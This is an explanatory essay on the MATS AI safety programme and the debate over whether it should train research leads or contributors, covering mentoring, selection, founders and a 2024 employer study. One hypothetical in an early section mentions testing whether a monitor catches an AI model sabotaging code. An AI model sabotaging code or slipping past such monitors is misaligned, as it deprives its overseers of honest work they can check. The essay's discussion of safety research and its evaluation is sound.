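# MATS's aim of training research leads rather than research assistants

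## What MATS is and what it means by a research lead

MATS is a training programme for people who want to do AI safety research, which looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm as they become more capable. It pairs each participant with an established researcher, the mentor, for about three months of full-time work in Berkeley or London, and covers housing, meals, travel and computing. MATS originally stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, where ML is machine learning and alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The organisation now goes by Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. It calls its participants fellows, though for most of its history it called them scholars.

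The programme grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group that studies threats to humanity's survival. A pilot round in 2021–22 had five scholars. One of them, the physicist Ryan Kidd, then joined the leadership and is now chief executive. SERI opened applications for the next round in April 2022 and named six mentors. It planned four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week research sprint to test the match between scholar and mentor, and eight weeks of research in Berkeley.

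MATS is now an independent nonprofit, and much larger. When it advertised its summer 2026 cohort, it reported having had 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. During 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building. It already had tracks in empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, and systems security. The autumn cohort finished on 4 December 2026. The next begins on 19 January 2027, and MATS will pay its fellows $6,400 a month.

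Each track contains several streams, each led by one or more mentors. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week during the 10-to-12-week main phase, write a research plan around the midpoint and present their work at a closing symposium. Research managers, who are MATS staff, meet most fellows weekly to help with strategy and clear obstacles. Fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80 percent of those who applied got one.

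Mentors have a large say in whom they take. In 2022 each mentor wrote the questions for their applicants. MATS now screens applicants first, with a general application and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those on the empirical track then take standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. Mentors review the remaining applicants, often with interviews and work tests, and a matching process combines the mentors' and applicants' rankings.

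### Lead, contributor, assistant

The terms "research lead" and "research contributor" come from Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose career advice Rogers-Smith (2022) reproduced almost in full in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. Shah distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, from research contributors, who do so mainly by executing projects quickly. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, adopted Shah's term, and Gleave, Ortega and McGowan define a research lead as someone who "generates (and filters) research ideas and determines how to respond to results". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction in its *AI safety technical research career review*, and adds managing a team to the lead's work.

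In practice, a research lead chooses the question, decides what a result means for the next step, and is accountable if the whole direction turns out to be a waste of time. A contributor takes the direction from someone else and carries out the research, often improving it along the way, and may interpret results within the project. A research assistant is a junior contributor who works on a mentor's project under supervision and is accountable only for doing that work well.

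Shah warns that nobody can separate these activities completely. Leads need some skill in execution, and contributors need some skill in deciding how a project should proceed.

In machine learning, the first author of a paper is usually the person who did most of the work, so a first-author paper is good evidence that a scholar can carry out research, but it doesn't show who chose the question. In the MATS stream run by Anthropic's researchers, fellows hear project pitches from mentors, may pitch their own, and spend about a week trying projects out before they are matched. MATS says that each project's primary mentor is the main decision-maker on its key milestones, and that the work usually leads to a first-author or co-first-author paper. A fellow who takes up a mentor's pitch on those terms is a contributor, possibly an excellent one. The fellow becomes more than a contributor if the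 early results are unpromising and they work out that the question was badly posed, pick a better one and defend the change.

Now suppose a mentor asks an engineer to test whether a monitor catches an AI model sabotaging code. The engineer notices that the sabotaged samples are all longer than the honest ones, so a monitor could score well just by measuring length, and rebuilds the experiment. That takes judgement, and the result would have been worthless without it. But the mentor chose the question and will decide what to do with the answer, so the engineer is still a contributor, though one with good taste. To act as a lead, the engineer would have to reach a larger conclusion, such as that this whole family of tests is misleading, then propose what the team should study instead and take responsibility for the proposal.

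Job titles also don't reliably show who is a research lead. According to Rogers-Smith's guide, DeepMind distinguished research scientists from research engineers but let both lead projects if they could persuade their manager and collaborators, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave both the same title.

Definitions of a research lead also differ in how much they require. In a remark to which Holton replied, Kidd describes leads as people "who can scope and lead useful AIS research projects" (AIS is AI safety). Gleave and his co-authors distinguish leads by their strength at developing agendas. An agenda is a connected programme of research questions with a reason to think that answering them reduces risk from AI. This is a higher standard than Kidd's, because someone can run a sound six-month project without an agenda.

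### How MATS has worded its aim

The 2022 announcement set the higher standard: SERI wanted scholars to become researchers "capable of pursuing original agendas and mentoring further scholars". It thought the field was too young to have settled on one approach and wanted many agendas so that they would not all fail together. But in the same list of beliefs, it wrote that scholars might help mentors "by acting as research assistants", and that for the first few months it was generally more excited about scholars working on an established mentor's agenda than on their own.

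Kidd used the phrase "research leads" in a comment in November 2023. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, had announced the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme running that winter, and a reader asked how to choose between it and MATS. Kidd answered that MATS emphasised developing future research leads, and told the reader to "think accelerated PhD-style program rather than a traditional internship". In support he listed research strategy workshops, a four-month extension and significant opportunities for scholars to own their projects, "though the extent of this varies between mentors". He included that qualification even though comparing MATS with a competitor invited him to flatter it. The qualification is important because ownership of the project is most of what separates a doctorate from an internship.

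The programme's length also weakens the comparison. Gleave and his co-authors estimate that the skills of a research lead typically take around five years to acquire, but a fellow who completes the main phase and the longest extension now spends about fifteen months at MATS. If that estimate is right, the programme can finish training only those fellows who arrive with much of the training already done, and the rest will need more after they leave.

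In 2024, producing research leads was one of several aims at MATS. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues wrote in their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort that MATS prepares scholars to work at existing organisations, found new ones or pursue independent research. By the middle of that year, MATS planned to grow the field by producing hires for AI companies' safety teams, research leads, and new AI safety organisations. These categories overlap, since a founder usually needs a research agenda and a company's safety team needs leads as well as engineers. But a graduate who joins a safety team to run other people's experiments also counts as a success under that plan.

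MATS has since described its aim even more broadly. An earlier mission statement, still in Idealist's *Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars* listing, gave the main goal as helping scholars develop as alignment researchers. By November 2026 MATS described its main goal as growing the fields of AI safety and security research. In its current mission statement, MATS helps to "grow the next generation of researchers who can address the technical and strategic challenges" of increasingly capable AI, with no mention of leads. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argued that the field gives founders too little status compared with researchers, and by August 2026 MATS was advertising that it trains "researchers and founders". The older aim still appears in places, such as MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* page, where one mentor on the new founding track wants strong technical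 contributors who hope to move into lead positions.

The sequence has stayed constant. Today MATS promises that fellows and mentors will develop research directions together, "with increasing independence throughout the program", and it reserves the extension for people continuing independent research. How much independence a fellow starts with depends heavily on the stream. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and give fellows tactical freedom. In two biosecurity streams, fellows choose from a short list of projects. Another biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to scope their own project, including ideas the mentor has not thought of. On the founding track, the partners at Halcyon, which backs new organisations, give full freedom to fellows who plan to build a product or an organisation, and expect them to bring rough ideas of their own.

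MATS therefore treats assisting as a stage in training. When it says it trains research leads "rather than" assistants, it is describing what fellows should eventually become, and many will spend their first weeks, or the whole main phase, doing the kind of work an assistant does. Gleave and his co-authors similarly advise doctoral students to work on other people's ideas at first, then switch to their own after a year or two.

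### Depth, breadth and taste

Rocket and colleagues define three qualities that MATS selects and trains for: depth, breadth and taste. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field of AI safety, with enough technical ability to do novel research in it. Breadth is familiarity with AI safety organisations and agendas, knowledge of many useful theorems and facts from different subfields, and the ability to review a literature. Taste is good judgement about which questions and sub-questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and present findings, how to weigh the danger that the work makes AI more capable, and when to abandon a line of research.

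In May 2023 MATS was teaching an earlier version of this scheme, a "T-model of research" made up of breadth, depth and epistemology. Epistemology meant techniques such as identifying threat models (accounts of how AI could cause harm) and reasoning backwards from them to a problem one can work on now. By December 2023 MATS had replaced epistemology with taste. This moved the emphasis from methods a workshop can teach to judgement, which people mostly pick up by practice.

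A contributor needs depth, but the quality closest to the definition of a lead is taste in research ideas. Taste is also the hardest quality to train, because feedback is slow. Gleave and colleagues point out that testing an idea can easily take six months, so a researcher working alone may learn only twice a year whether an idea was any good. An experienced mentor can often judge a proposal at once and explain why. Someone who proposes an idea every week therefore gets weekly feedback, and in time learns to predict the mentor's judgment and eventually to disagree with it. This is the best argument for having future leads begin under a mentor, but it applies only if they propose ideas. A fellow who spends the whole programme on an assigned project gets much less of this practice.

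Gleave and his co-authors concede that a conventional doctorate trains people to predict whether a project will work but does little to teach them to judge whether the outcome matters for safety. MATS addresses that gap by giving participants breadth through seminars, strategy discussions and a large cohort whose members work on different agendas.

MATS has been slower to select for research taste than for technical skill. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, it bought general programming tests from CodeSignal, and 40 percent of accepted scholars had perfect scores, against 15 percent of applicants. Mentors also turned down some people with perfect scores, so they were looking for other things as well. On the empirical track, MATS uses a standardised assessment of research taste to try to screen directly for the quality a research lead needs.

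The winter 2023–24 scholars rated their own improvement on a ten-point scale, averaging 1.93 points for breadth, 1.53 for technical depth and 1.35 for taste. These are self-assessments with no comparison group, and the differences between the three averages are small. The order is what one would expect from a programme lasting a few months.

### Why acceleration comes before conversion

Programmes that want more AI safety research can convert people who would otherwise do something else, or accelerate people who are already close to the field. MATS prioritises acceleration. Kidd explained why in a reply to *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), which evaluated a shorter and more introductory programme.

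Holton and Yagudin judged the camp by how many researchers it added to the field. They modelled a field's productivity as the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their individual productivity and how well the field allocates them to projects. They argued that the last three have ceilings, while the number of researchers can keep growing. They estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per added researcher, and they assumed that established researchers got no lasting benefit.

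Kidd replied that producing a researcher takes a long time and that many people drop out along the way. It often requires apprenticeship, because some of what a mentor knows is hard to write down, and mentors are scarce. He did not think MATS was short of capable applicants, since it accepted about 15 percent and many of those it rejected were already proficient researchers or engineers with no better option. He thought that without such programmes, junior researchers would get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

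The disagreement is partly about which term of the equation a programme can change. Holton and Yagudin left individual productivity out of their estimate because it is hard to measure and because a camp of a few weeks probably cannot change how good a researcher someone becomes. A programme that hopes to produce research leads depends on being able to raise that productivity. Kidd's case rests on the scarcity of mentors, and MATS has some evidence for it, since 95 percent of the mentors surveyed in winter 2023–24 said that one more scholar would take time away from their own projects. If mentor time is the limit, it makes sense to spend it on the people who will gain most from it. The argument also assumes that these are the people nearest the field. Kidd's support for that was largely that scholars with earlier AI safety experience generally believed MATS had been much better than their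 alternatives.

Holton accepted that the programmes complement each other and that MATS is a next step for many people who have been through the camp. MATS accelerates people already pursuing alignment research, but it also brings in newcomers. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24 percent of the 2023–24 scholars chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 percent chose independent alignment research with a mentor, and 21 percent chose working at a technology company outside alignment. Applicants in 2026 need no previous AI safety experience, and MATS invites technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning.

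## The argument that research leads are the bottleneck

Kidd set out his case for training research leads in a two-page memo of 7 May 2023, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*. It consists of notes under three headings, which he called cruxes (claims on which a disagreement turns), and he left the conclusion unstated. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. AI safety should pursue more research directions at the same time.
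2. The main obstacle is a shortage of good research leads.
3. The best way to produce leads sooner is to give people an experienced mentor and a cohort of peers.
4. People who want the field to grow should therefore put money and mentors' time into programmes that do this.

Kidd was one of the people running MATS, so he had a stake in the conclusion. He also gave most of his points only a line or two, and some need more support.

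### Should more research run at once?

Kidd's first reason was that if very capable AI arrives soon, the existing teams may not have time to work through the problem one step after another. He also kept SERI's reason for wanting many agendas, which was that they should not all fail together. Suppose two approaches each have a 30 percent chance of working. If the same flaw would cause both to fail, funding both is little better than funding one, but if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51 percent. He especially wanted more plans for the worst case.

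He also argued that the new funders entering the field would need technical and executive leaders, and might choose worse people if no well-informed safety researchers were available. He thought alignment organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its ability to manage research loses its focus. If so, the field has to grow by adding organisations, and each needs someone to decide what it works on.

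Short timelines weaken the case for training leads, though. Gleave (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, agreed that leads were a key bottleneck. But he estimated that training one takes five years, and accepted that this looks like a poor investment to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. If transformative AI is ten years away, a new lead would have about five years to do useful work. The argument therefore works best for timelines that are neither very short nor very long.

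By 2026 some people doubted that there was time even for the early stages of training. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argued for more investment in people. One commenter, who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, thought AI systems would overtake newly trained people at AI research. Another replied that newcomers don't need five years of experience to be useful, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in what they know. That reply is a good defence of training contributors, but it supports training leads only if AI also helps people acquire judgement faster.

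The main objection to rapid growth had appeared by 2022, when an influential memo argued that "mass movement building" would dilute the quality of the field. By May 2023, critics were also saying that training programmes produced more researchers than there were jobs, and that some of those researchers would end up making AI more capable. In a reply that MATS published three days before Kidd's own memo, he accepted that the concerns were real.

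On jobs, he pointed to alumni who had started teams and were hiring, and he expected more funders and organisations to appear. This reply depends on the programme producing people who can direct research, because graduates who need direction add to the number looking for jobs instead of creating jobs for others. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded the organisation Apollo Research, guessed in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method and that having just founded an organisation biased him.

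MATS responded to the concern that it supplies people to AI companies by saying that its median scholar was already a master's or doctoral student in a technical field and would probably have worked in AI anyway. Kidd thought one more median scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, so a cohort would do more good than harm even if it lost between one and five people to capabilities work. But MATS selects unusually able people, and those it loses may be well above the median. In the comments, Kidd conceded to his critics that slower, more careful serial research would be prudent if timelines were longer.

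People were still arguing about dilution in November 2025, when Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he did not really understand the worry, since grantmakers and selective programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply. A critic who had selected grants for the Long-Term Future Fund answered that some rejected applicants turn against the people judging them or press for lower standards, which makes every signal of quality less reliable. The critic also thought the median MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts.

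Kidd replied that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, job placements and programming scores had risen. The critic answered that one would expect the acceptance rate to fall if the pressure on selection is growing, and suspected that mentor ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill above all.

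They could both be right about the same cohort. Kidd attributed the change to a move from theoretical to empirical research. MATS uses the term "Connectors" for people who link theory to experiment and open new directions. Kidd agreed that the share of strong Connectors seemed to have fallen, but he thought their number had generally grown. For a programme that wants leads, the number matters more than the share, as long as mentors can still identify these people and give them enough time.

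### Are leads what is missing?

Kidd wrote that contributors are "a serial bottleneck" and leads "a parallel bottleneck". The terms come from computing, where a serial process takes one step at a time and a parallel one runs many at once. If ten projects each had one lead and three engineers, ten more engineers would help every project finish sooner, but they would not start an eleventh, because nobody would be free to decide what it should investigate. One more lead could start it, even if that meant borrowing engineers and slowing the other ten a little. Whether the field is short of engineers or leads therefore depends on whether it wants to finish existing projects sooner or start new ones. If a few existing directions are clearly the right ones, it should hire engineers to pursue them faster.

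He also thought contributors were easier to find. Bootcamps such as MLAB and ARENA, which teach machine learning engineering to people interested in alignment, can run at scale because machine learning tutors are plentiful, whereas training a lead takes time from alignment researchers, who are scarce. Contributors don't have to share the field's values as fully as leads do, which widens the pool, and engineers cost less than scientists.

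His better reason was that somebody has to "own" the threat model and the theory of change, the account of how the research reduces risk. In most sciences, researchers eventually learn from experiments if they are on the wrong track. Kidd thought alignment had little of this "ground truth", with the possible exception of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. Much of the work that is ready to start could also make AI more capable, so someone has to weigh that risk against the safety benefit. Threat models also shift when a new kind of AI system appears, and a team of good engineers without a lead to change the agenda could keep producing competent papers about a danger that no longer matters.

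Kidd supported his claim of a shortage of leads with a handful of examples, most of which have other explanations. Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, had shrunk from a peak of 15 researchers to about 10, partly, he wrote, because it could not train or hire more research managers. But managing researchers is only part of leading research, and a good manager may have no research agenda. One Redwood insider blamed growing too quickly with inexperienced management. That better supports Kidd's view that organisations should stay small than the view that the field lacks people with ideas.

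The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of alignment, looks like a better example. When Vivek Hebbar joined, MIRI hired five people at once despite a long hiring freeze. Thomas Kwa joined the team because Hebbar impressed him, so a promising lead did attract people. But according to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), the team kept dropping problems after a few days or months because it found them intractable or irrelevant, and after a year Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed with our output".

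Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, the unusual methods of its mentor, Nate Soares, and difficulty communicating with Soares. One member had a master's degree in physics, nobody else had more than 18 months of research experience, and many had done only MATS. Kwa had gone part-time around March 2023, two months before Kidd used the project as an example, because it wasn't producing concrete problems to work on. This is one person's account of one team in an unusually hard area, but it shows that having a lead can make it possible to hire a team that still produces little research.

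The other examples could have causes besides a shortage of leads. Anthropic's safety teams stayed small while the company was hiring heavily, but it could have been unable to find leads or have preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Few alignment organisations had formed despite great interest, and Hobbhahn thought funding was a large part of the reason. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a source of money for the field, had collapsed, and some earlier grants had disappointed funders and may have made them cautious.

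Hobbhahn accepted that few people could both build an organisation and steer an agenda, but he thought people could learn to lead by trying. He knew many with no such experience whom he would trust with an agenda for 3 to 10 people. They could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work and develop their own ideas later. If he is right, leads are scarce partly because there are too few organisations. Kwa's year at MIRI is a reason for caution, although the team there was trying to solve a hard problem from scratch, which is much riskier than starting with a replication.

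It is also unclear who would employ the new leads. Ryan Carey, a research lead, commented on Gleave's post that the field needed more leads but that it was hard to feel good about persuading anyone to become one. He wrote that large funders mostly invited proposals in narrow areas, which somewhat undermined the point of having one's own research direction. Academic jobs involved heavy teaching and paid much less than contributor roles. Small funders could take more than three months to decide and then fund only a year of work. Carey also wrote that part of him wanted to leave AI safety for a while.

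Gleave replied that demand for leads was huge in general, but that the people who hire and fund them often have narrow interests and little time to understand unfamiliar work. If he is right, the field is short of leads whose agendas funders already like, and may have more leads with other agendas than it will support. This is a serious problem for Kidd's argument, because he wanted more leads in order to get new approaches. Training more of them would achieve less than he hoped unless funders changed as well.

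Carey proposed an organisation that would hire leads whatever their agenda and help them apply for grants. Another commenter, L Rudolf L, doubted that it could choose leads well, since researchers are best at judging ideas in their own area. Funding for the field has grown since then. *Building the field of AI safety*, a page of posts on the EA Forum, lists a September 2026 announcement that Kairos had raised $50 million for "talent infrastructure", though more training does not by itself give leads somewhere to work.

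### Learning from a mentor without deferring

In Kidd's scheme, scholars got quick feedback and unwritten knowledge from their mentor and criticism from their cohort. He wanted them to play "builder/breaker", in which one person proposes a plan and another looks for a fatal flaw in it. He also liked teams that combined a theorist, an experimenter and a "distiller", who explains the work clearly.

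Kidd advised scholars to "download, but don't defer", meaning that they should learn a mentor's reasoning well enough to reproduce it, but not accept the conclusions just because the mentor holds them. He gave the example of Joe Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI, which breaks the risk into a chain of conditions and multiplies their probabilities. Someone who understands the model can put in different numbers or argue that Carlsmith divided the problem up wrongly. Kidd said that MATS scholars had usefully criticised their own mentors' agendas, and cited critiques of three theoretical programmes.

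A reader of the May 2023 post thought this emphasis was misplaced. The reader argued that novices should defer to experts at first, because inexperienced people pick up naive views partly by learning from one another instead of from experts. Kidd answered that MATS was trying to avoid two failures. The field fills with overconfident beginners who repeat basic mistakes if nobody learns experts' models, but it gets stuck in its existing paradigms, with nobody examining the assumptions, if everyone learns those models and defers to them.

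MATS therefore generally refused to take scholars without a mentor, and selected people for their ability to absorb a mentor's thinking. To discourage deference, it required scholars to produce a research plan one month into the in-person phase, naming the threat they were addressing and explaining how their project would help. It also mixed people from different streams in housing and discussion groups, and several scholars switched mentors when their interests diverged. Kidd and the reader both wanted novices to begin by absorbing what a mentor knows, and differed mostly over how soon novices should start to argue.

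Arguing with a mentor can be hard. Kwa told Bird Concept and Raemon that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had a mistaken approach, and that this conditioned the team to voice less disagreement. Soares also withheld most of his detailed models because he feared they would help make AI more capable, so the team could not properly learn how he thought. The team saw Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of six, and Kwa thought a short meeting every week would have been better.

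Working on a mentor's agenda may not make a researcher independent, even if the mentor is good. Gleave thought most people were unlikely to become leads by working as contributors, because companies often set agendas from the top, safety nonprofits often already have one, and assistants in academic labs usually carry out other people's ideas. But he thought a year or two of such work could be a good start. The main phase of MATS is much shorter than that, so a fellow who spends all of it on a mentor's project loses little if their next job lets them propose ideas.

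MATS seems to have taken this into account when it chose mentors. Kidd said in 2025 that one of two mentors MATS had stopped taking seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar, although the selection committee's advice and scholars' feedback also informed the decision. But he also said that MATS was placing people "predominantly as 'Iterators'", its term for strong empirical researchers who run experiments in fast feedback loops. An Iterator can become a lead, but skill at experiments was not the ability his memo had described as scarce.

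This method can grow only as far as mentors' time allows. Gleave thought most people need at least an hour every other week with someone who has good judgement about research ideas and can teach that judgement. Hobbhahn answered that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, and that many capable mentors worked at companies where they taught few newcomers. MATS has since had plenty of volunteers. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026. Either few of the new applicants were good enough, or MATS lacked the capacity to use them, in which case a shortage of mentors was no longer its main bottleneck.

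### From leads to founders

If organisations should stay small and the field needs many more leads, somebody has to found new organisations for them to work in. Kidd had listed the lack of new organisations as a symptom in 2023. By November 2025 he was calling training programmes and founders "the primary constraints" on growth. He attributed the shortage of founders to their low status and often lower pay, and argued that the cautious, theoretical people most drawn to worrying about AI are often not the kind who start companies. He described the essay as "hot takes" with less support than he would like, and declared his interest as a founder.

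Kidd first wrote that mentor applications to MATS were growing 1.5-fold a year, but the EA Forum version of *AI safety undervalues founders* gives 2.2-fold for mentors and 1.8-fold for fellows. In both versions, "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold a year. Kidd wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of about 33 to 78 percent a year. Growth of 25 percent a year would make it about six times larger.

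For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that non-technical safety organisations and their staff were growing by about 30 percent a year, so the lower target looks within reach and the upper one would require a large change. However, the gap between applications and deployed researchers does not show that founders are in short supply, because a shortage of money, jobs or good applicants would produce the same gap.

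In the comments, the critic of MATS's selection objected that anyone who only wants the field to grow could join a large existing organisation, which can absorb many people. Another commenter thought founders add most when they take on a problem everyone else is neglecting, and worried that Kidd's advice would lead to a fifth evaluations company or a fourth interpretability lab. Such duplication could weaken the case for parallel research, because five organisations with the same approach can all fail for the same reason.

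Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, replied that founders constantly have to make hard judgements without a mentor, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He generally recommended founding only after some experience in the field, and struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder. Kidd answered that people learn founding, like research, by doing it. He reminded Nanda that he had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS took him on as a mentor. Kidd said he would make that bet again.

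It was a good bet, but Nanda was taking on scholars inside an established programme, which is less risky than running an organisation alone. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, but made an exception for organisations that work on field-building, advocacy or products. A founder of a research organisation therefore has to be a research lead who can also run a company, and such people must be rarer than research leads.

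In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal argued that many of the marginal hires at larger safety organisations could found, or join early, organisations that build the field's capacity, and would have more impact there. They would bring more experience than someone fresh from a training programme, but each one who left would leave the larger organisations with one fewer person doing technical or policy work.

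## The case for training people who execute

Kidd's memo treated contributors as easier to hire, but Anthropic had struggled to hire them. In November 2021, Anthropic engineer Andy Jones used *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* to ask for people who could write pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) for major machine learning libraries, "as this is what all our research reduces to". Jones thought the language model GPT-3 had changed the field by giving safety researchers a real system to experiment on. The experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to work on anything that size. Jones was recruiting and had reason to stress the shortage, but several other safety organisations had told Jones the same thing.

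The general argument is that labs have more ideas than people to test them. Suppose a team has 40 experiments to run, each of which takes one person a month. Four people would need ten months, and five would need eight. A 41st idea would help only if it were better than those the team already has. On this view, MATS should train strong experimenters and research engineers, who can be useful within months, before it spends mentors' time on leads who may take years to develop. A weak experimenter also does less damage than a weak lead, who can waste a year of the whole team's work.

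But if half of those 40 experiments are not worth running, someone who can identify them saves the team as much time as doubling its staff would. A long list doesn't show that a team needs more people to run experiments unless most of the experiments on it are worth running.

### What employers told MATS in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews, each half an hour to two hours long, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and other prominent people in AI safety. They began the project to check a claim they kept hearing, that the field's main bottleneck was research leadership. Kidd, who managed and edited the study, had made that claim himself a year earlier. In May, yams (a pen name), Carson Jones of MATS and colleagues published the results in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

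They sorted researchers into three archetypes. Connectors link theory to experiment, using their own theoretical models to choose what to test. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are among the examples. Iterators experiment quickly and let each result guide the next test. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but their main strengths are communicating and managing people and projects. They don't often generate research ideas. The archetypes are loose, and experienced people are often hard to place in just one.

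The interviewees' priorities depended on where they worked:

| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

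The companies had a large backlog of experiments, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's vision and had little use for a second. One interviewee, asked by yams and colleagues about hiring another "big ideas" person, said the field already had many "who don't actually have very good ideas". Organisations approaching 20 staff needed managers, and several had found that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

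In a footnote, the authors called the claim about leadership "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there soft skills often mattered more than high-level insight. This partly corrects Kidd's memo, and Kidd's part in the study makes the correction more credible. However, the authors reached the finding early in the project and gave no counts, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 31 agreed. They also confined the study to research on current and foreseeable AI technology, where most of the jobs and money were. That leaves out some of the theoretical work where demand for Connectors might be highest.

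### Iterators can be leads

Iterators can be research leads too, so low demand for Connectors does not mean low demand for research leads. The authors' main example of an Iterator is Ethan Perez, who led a safety team at Anthropic, and they also name Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. At the time, Nanda was running an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Olah was leading interpretability research at Anthropic, which he had co-founded, and Hendrycks was directing the Center for AI Safety. Their ideas came more from experiments than from theory, but all four were research leads. They chose research questions, decided how to respond to results and directed other people.

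Kidd made a similar point in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from around the start of 2026. He said that everyone wants to be an "ideas guy" but very few people want to hire one. He also corrected the suggestion that Iterators are just engineers, describing them as active researchers with strong taste who advance the frontier without creating new paradigms.

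The 2024 interviewees also cared about experience. An experienced Iterator can predict how an experiment will turn out and act on the result without a formal write-up. A beginner may work on something only because other people have called it useful. The companies were most excited about experienced Iterators, while small organisations wanted some experience but not necessarily a lot.

MATS decided to favour Iterators in selection because they were easier to identify, train and place, and because with enough experience they often fit well in roles meant for Connectors. It also decided not to select strongly against Amplifiers, and to treat the programme as a residency for Connectors, without putting much weight on their short-term output.

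Iterators are easier to identify largely because their speed is visible. The authors suggested comparing how many papers or code contributions two people produced in the same time, or which of two applicants with equal programming scores finished sooner. Most interviewees thought that finding a good Connector took weeks of conversation with several experts. MATS therefore risks choosing people for how fast they work and hoping that they will develop judgement later. The authors admitted that the results of a ten-week research phase depend heavily on selection, and that picking people who are already "90 percent of the way there" is more reliable.

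In their account, an Iterator develops taste by running many experiments while taking part in the field's debates, though some may never lead a team. Gleave doubted that most contributors become leads this way. A lot depends on who chooses the follow-up experiments, because Iterators get frequent practice in a lead's judgement if they choose them and very little if they receive a list of runs each Monday.

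### From a wish list to a cohort

In the comments on their study, the authors wrote that many interviewees said they wanted about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. A MATS cohort of 60 in those proportions would have 49 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one Connector, or 48, 10 and two.

A cohort like that could still contain many future leads. If ten Amplifiers managed 48 or 49 Iterators, there would be ten teams of about five, and someone in each team would have to decide what to try after a surprising result. One or two Connectors could hardly do that for all ten teams, and most Amplifiers would not be suited to it. If one senior Iterator in each team made those decisions, the cohort would have 11 or 12 leads, about a fifth of the total, of whom only one or two would be Connectors.

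The wish list is a poor guide to selecting fellows, though, because it describes what employers wanted to add to organisations that already had leaders. Employers can also promote managers from within or hire them from outside the field, where people with management skills are plentiful. The authors estimated that each manager lets an organisation take on 5 to 10 more Iterators, so 50 Iterators might need only 5 Amplifiers.

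### Objections to the 2024 study

One reader said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need was "a bit like asking a company how many CEOs they want". A company with a good chief executive will say none, even if the economy needs many more companies. The authors replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need, because that depended on the field's overall strategy.

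That is a large omission, because Kidd wanted leads partly so that they could start new teams and organisations. The objection is weaker against the funders' answers, since a funder can pay for a new direction if it wants one. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants and preferred proposals within a few established directions to many speculative new agendas.

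Another reader expected diminishing returns, because a hundred people already working on interpretability would have found most of the easy results. The authors thought each agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money. But they meant their advice to apply "for at least a few months", and they still thought Connectors were necessary. They thought five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more on mechanistic interpretability than 30 Iterators. They gave no evidence for that comparison, but if it is even roughly right, the mix of people matters more than the number who can run experiments.

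A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought the study undervalued both managers and research engineers. The team considered managers its most important hires and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. The commenter wrote that the team's recent paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, would have been impossible without research engineers solving very hard engineering problems.

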